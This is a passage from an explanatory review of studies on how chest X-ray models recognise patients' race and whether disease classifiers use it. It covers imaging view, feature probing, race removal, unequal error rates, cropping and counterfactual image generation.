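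A network could still tell men from women in the distorted images almost as well as before (0.986, compared with 0.992), so the images remained quite readable. The cues for race therefore seem easier to disrupt than those for sex. They may depend on proportions, or on how large the patient appears and at what angle, which would include both body build and the technician's framing. Shrinking an image also removes fine detail, so the experiment doesn't isolate any of these.

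The average AUC for disease detection over ten findings fell only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.724. The benefit for fairness was also small, with the gap in error rates between racial groups going from 0.055 to 0.052, which the paper reports as a reduction of 5.45%. The 95% intervals were 0.010 to 0.100 before and 0.007 to 0.097 after, so it's unclear whether the gap narrowed at all.

Wang and colleagues also drew heat maps. In one example, the maps for a disease, race, age and sex all looked similar, so they didn't show what distinguished the four tasks. In their discussion, they call saliency maps "notoriously unreliable", but they also cite averaged maps as evidence that their new networks rely less on demographic cues.

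### How the hospital took the X-ray

The view of a chest X-ray is the direction the beam travels through the body. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the beam enters through the back (posteroanterior). Patients too ill to stand often get an X-ray in bed from a portable machine, with the beam entering through the chest (anteroposterior). The heart looks larger in the anteroposterior view, and the arms and shoulders lie differently.

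A 2024 study by William Lotter in *Nature Communications* linked such technical factors to race recognition. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites it as showing that the view and other recording settings contribute strongly to a network's ability to detect race.

A network can't predict race well from a single cue of this kind unless the groups differ a lot on it. Suppose that 70% of one group's X-rays and 50% of another's came from portable machines. A network that identified portable X-rays perfectly, but used no other cue, would distinguish the groups with an AUC of only 0.60. To reach 0.97 or more, it would need much stronger cues or a combination of many weak ones.

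### Asking an AI system to describe the difference

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes in words how two large sets of X-rays differ. It takes 20 images from each set, and one AI model writes a description of each image. A language model uses the descriptions and images to propose differences, such as "more fluid around the lungs". Another model then measures how well each proposal matches every image in both sets. A proposal's score is its average match in the first set minus its average match in the second. The system repeats this a few times, zooming in on promising regions.

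Shen and colleagues trained a vision transformer to recognise race, using 5,000 X-rays each from White, Asian and Black patients. They then used RadDiff to compare the images the network labelled White with those it labelled Asian, including only images labelled with more than 95% confidence. The "White" images more often showed medical devices, such as breathing tubes and ports for giving drugs, and fluid around the lungs. Seven of the ten main differences for the "Asian" images were normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that models recognise race largely through "non-biological confounders", such as differences in how hospitals treat and image patients.

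That conclusion goes well beyond what the experiment showed. RadDiff lists differences between two groups of images, but the network may not have used any of them. If the network labelled patients White because of their body build, and those patients also happened to be sicker, breathing tubes would appear on the list even though they had no effect on the labels. The team could have tested for an effect by erasing the tubes and running the network again. It also didn't match the groups by age or sex, although it matched patients by one or both in its two other medical comparisons.

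The network was also much weaker than Gichoya and colleagues' race models. It was right about 75% of the time (guessing among three equal groups would give 33%), and the comparison covered only its most confident answers. It may have learned to use different information than a network with an AUC of 0.98 does. Devices and disease can't fully explain the stronger models' performance, because those models still reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 on patients without any visible disease.

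RadDiff makes many mistakes. Its top answer scored 47% on 57 test comparisons that radiologists had checked, and 23% on the hardest ones. It also uses the vocabulary of radiology reports, which describe tubes and diseases but rarely an image's overall brightness, so it would probably miss the cue that Burns and colleagues found. Shen and colleagues say their network "underdiagnoses" Asian patients, but it predicts only race, so it can't miss a disease. A simpler explanation is that the Asian patients in this selection had fewer abnormalities.

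### How much of the signal is explained

Only part of the race signal has an explanation, and nobody has measured how large that part is. The closest figure comes from the shades of grey. A model that uses only the shades has an AUC of 0.77, so it ranks 23 of 100 pairs of patients wrongly, while the best networks with the whole image rank one to three wrongly. These figures don't show what share of the signal the shades explain, because AUCs aren't additive. Two cues that each give 0.77 might give 0.77 together if they carry the same information, or far more if they are independent.

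The view and other technical settings contribute to the models' race predictions, and devices may too. The recorded patient characteristics that Gichoya and colleagues tested predicted race poorly. To explain the predictions convincingly, researchers would have to remove all the known cues at once and show that a newly trained network could barely do better than chance. None of these experiments came close to that result, as AUCs were still 0.71 to 0.83 even with badly distorted images.

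### Finding race in a disease model

Most hospitals have no use for a program that predicts race. The practical concern is that a program for detecting disease might recognise race and let it influence the diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues had shown that a disease network's internal features can predict race once someone trains a new final layer on them. Glocker and colleagues repeated this test on CheXpert with networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays:

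| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The figures are AUCs for identifying each group. A network previously trained only on photographs of things like dogs and cars did as well as the disease networks. Its features describe general edges and textures, and the new final layer learned to combine them to predict race. The test therefore can't show that a disease network has learned to recognise race, or that it uses race in its diagnoses.

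Glocker and colleagues then trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. If race helped with diagnosis, we might expect the features for race and disease to overlap. They looked for the main directions in which the features varied between patients. The strongest direction mostly separated men from women, the second separated sick from healthy patients, and the third and fourth separated racial groups. These directions are at right angles, which suggests that the network represented race and disease largely separately.

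The team found no strong evidence that diagnosis used race, but didn't rule it out. In the ordinary disease network, the scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were distributed differently for Black patients, even after the team evened out age and disease rates between the groups. The team warns that inspecting plots by eye can miss weak connections. Sutariya and Petersen report that the same team's *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found larger differences between racial groups in the features of a foundation model, a large model that others adapt to many tasks.

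### Removing race from the features

A more direct approach is to remove the information about race from the features and see whether diagnosis gets worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for six models on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They essentially subtracted the average for the patient's racial group from each feature. If a feature averages 5 for Black patients and 3 for White patients, both averages are 0 afterwards. They then trained a new classifier on the altered features and compared its AUC, averaged over ten findings, with that of the original classifier.

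| Information removed | AUC for predicting it from the features | Loss in AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex and race were easier to predict from the features than heart failure was, but removing them barely reduced the model's performance. The effect of removing a characteristic depended more on how closely it was associated with the finding than on how easily it could be predicted. Heart failure often causes an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so information about heart failure in the features helps a model detect those findings.

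This is good evidence that the models don't need race for accurate diagnosis, but weaker evidence that they don't use it. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, as Hooker and colleagues did in ROAR, and a new classifier can switch to other information. The overall AUC can also miss the use of race. A classifier could use race to add a little to every Black patient's disease score and lose hardly any AUC.

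Subtracting averages also leaves a lot of information about race in the features. If the remaining values are −2 and 2 in one group and −1 and 1 in the other, both groups average 0, but the size of a value still reveals the group. A small neural network could still predict race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91. When Kim and colleagues used a stronger removal method on five characteristics, race and sex again mattered least, with an effect about a fifth as large as that of heart failure. They tested models with fixed features, but hospitals often use models that developers have trained further for a particular task.

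### Unequal errors

Much of the concern about race in disease models comes from differences in error rates between racial groups, which Gichoya and colleagues set out to explain. The concern is especially about underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defines as falsely declaring a patient healthy. If these differences are larger in models that encode race more strongly, those models may be using race as a shortcut.

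Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, looked for this pattern in 3,456 models they trained on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the training method and other settings. Three of the five correlations they highlight involve only age or sex, but the pattern held for race too. For pleural effusion, the correlation between how well the features predicted race and the gap in missed diagnoses between Black and White patients was 0.71.

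Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, although they acknowledge that a model may encode race without using it. The correlation fits their conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the models were trained differently, and a setting that makes features richer in general could both strengthen the race signal and change which patients the model misses. Some of their training methods deliberately remove information about the patient's group, and these could close gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. That is better evidence, but these methods also change other features, and the improvement didn't reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and characteristic, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere.

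Error rates can also differ between racial groups when a model doesn't use race. A classifier gives each scan a score, and a hospital chooses the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Suppose many patients in one group have old lung scars that slightly raise their pneumonia scores. With the same threshold for everyone, this group will get more false alarms and fewer missed cases, even if the model can't recognise race. The AUC within each group may still be identical, because adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change their order.

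*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC. But the false alarm rate differed significantly by race in 107 models on MIMIC-CXR and 54 on CheXpert. In the median model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding on MIMIC-CXR, and 6 on CheXpert. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the models typically gave false alarms for 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of White patients, but they detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients.

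The pattern was about as strong when the features came from a network with random weights. A model can therefore make unequal errors without learning features for race. This doesn't completely rule out the use of race, since Glocker and colleagues had found that even random features carry some information about it. Balancing the races in the data used to train the features also made no clear difference.

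Part of the gap in errors comes from the mix of patients in the test data. When Glocker and colleagues evened out age and disease rates between racial groups, the share of sick Black patients whom their CheXpert model wrongly classified as having no findings fell from 23% to 20%, the same as for White patients. A gap remained for pleural effusion, which the model detected in 72% of Black patients and 78% of White patients who had it.

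Another part comes from the view. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter reduced underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each view. For example, a program might declare patients healthy if their "healthy" score is above 0.6, but score standing patients 0.1 higher than equally ill patients in bed. An ill patient who scores 0.55 in bed would score 0.65 standing up, and the program would miss the disease. If one racial group has more standing X-rays, it will have more missed diagnoses. Raising the threshold to 0.7 for standing patients would fix this without using any information about race.

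But the view doesn't explain all the unequal errors. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only X-rays with the same view from the same hospital, the racial difference in false alarms was still significant in 102 of the 117 models. When they also held age fixed, it was significant in 88, although smaller groups make it harder to reach significance.

### Cropping to the lungs

If part of the race signal comes from the edges of the image, cutting them off should weaken it. Sutariya and Petersen tested this on a disease network trained on MIMIC-CXR. They tried two ways of concentrating on the lungs. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, and cropping cuts the image to a rectangle that contains the lungs. They also tried a form of histogram equalisation that works on small tiles of the image. For each version, they trained a new final layer to predict race from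 the disease network's features:

| Images | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnosis AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Equalised in tiles | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Cropping lowered the race AUC on outside data from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely reduced diagnostic accuracy. Masking lowered the AUC further but made diagnosis clearly worse at the other hospital. Equalising the tiles had no noticeable effect, which again suggests that overall brightness isn't essential.

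Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping to reduce the encoding of race, but on MIMIC-CXR the race AUC did not fall, so the features still contained as much usable information about race at the hospital where the network had learned. Transfer to another hospital did get worse, possibly because cropping removed cues that both hospitals share and left local ones, which the new final layer then relied on.

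Cropping had a mixed effect on fairness. The average racial difference in diagnostic AUC fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but rose slightly on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.033 to 0.035. The network's race signal was already weak before cropping, and the team had taken several precautions, such as using only frontal views and one X-ray per patient. Cropping might have a larger effect on a network trained without such precautions.

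### Changing only the race

The most direct test of whether a disease model uses race would be to change the race-related appearance of a scan, leave everything else alone and see whether the diagnosis changes. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, approximate this with a generative model:

1. Compress each X-ray into a short code and remove as much information about race from the code as possible.
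2. Use the code to generate an Asian, a Black and a White version of the same X-ray.
3. Run the disease model on each version.
4. Test statistically whether its answers depend on the version.

A separate race classifier assigned 89% to 94% of the generated images to the intended group. Ma and colleagues first tried the test on artificial data, where they could calculate whether a model depended on the attribute. The test flagged 96.1% of the models that did, but also wrongly flagged 22.0% of those that depended on it little or not at all.

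They then tested 100 disease classifiers on each of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The test flagged about 96% of the strongly biased classifiers and about 15% of the least biased ones. Nobody knows which of these classifiers really depend on race, so the team sorted them by a score that relies on the same generative model as the test. Any mistake that model makes when changing a patient's race would affect both the test and the score used to evaluate it.

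For pleural effusion, all the classifiers on both datasets had low scores, meaning their predictions often changed with the race of the generated image. Pleural effusion is also the condition for which Glocker and colleagues could not remove the racial gap by balancing the patients, so the two results may mean that the models really do use race.

But generating the images could also have changed the amount of fluid. In CheXpert, 41% of White patients' X-rays and 33% of Black patients' X-rays show an effusion, and a generative model may learn that difference along with others between the groups. Turning a Black patient's X-ray into a White patient's could then add a little fluid, just as *RoentMod* enlarged hearts without being instructed to. A disease model would be right to respond to that extra fluid. The race classifier's output and the team's measure of image realism can't detect this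 problem, but radiologists could check for it by comparing the fluid in the different versions of each scan.
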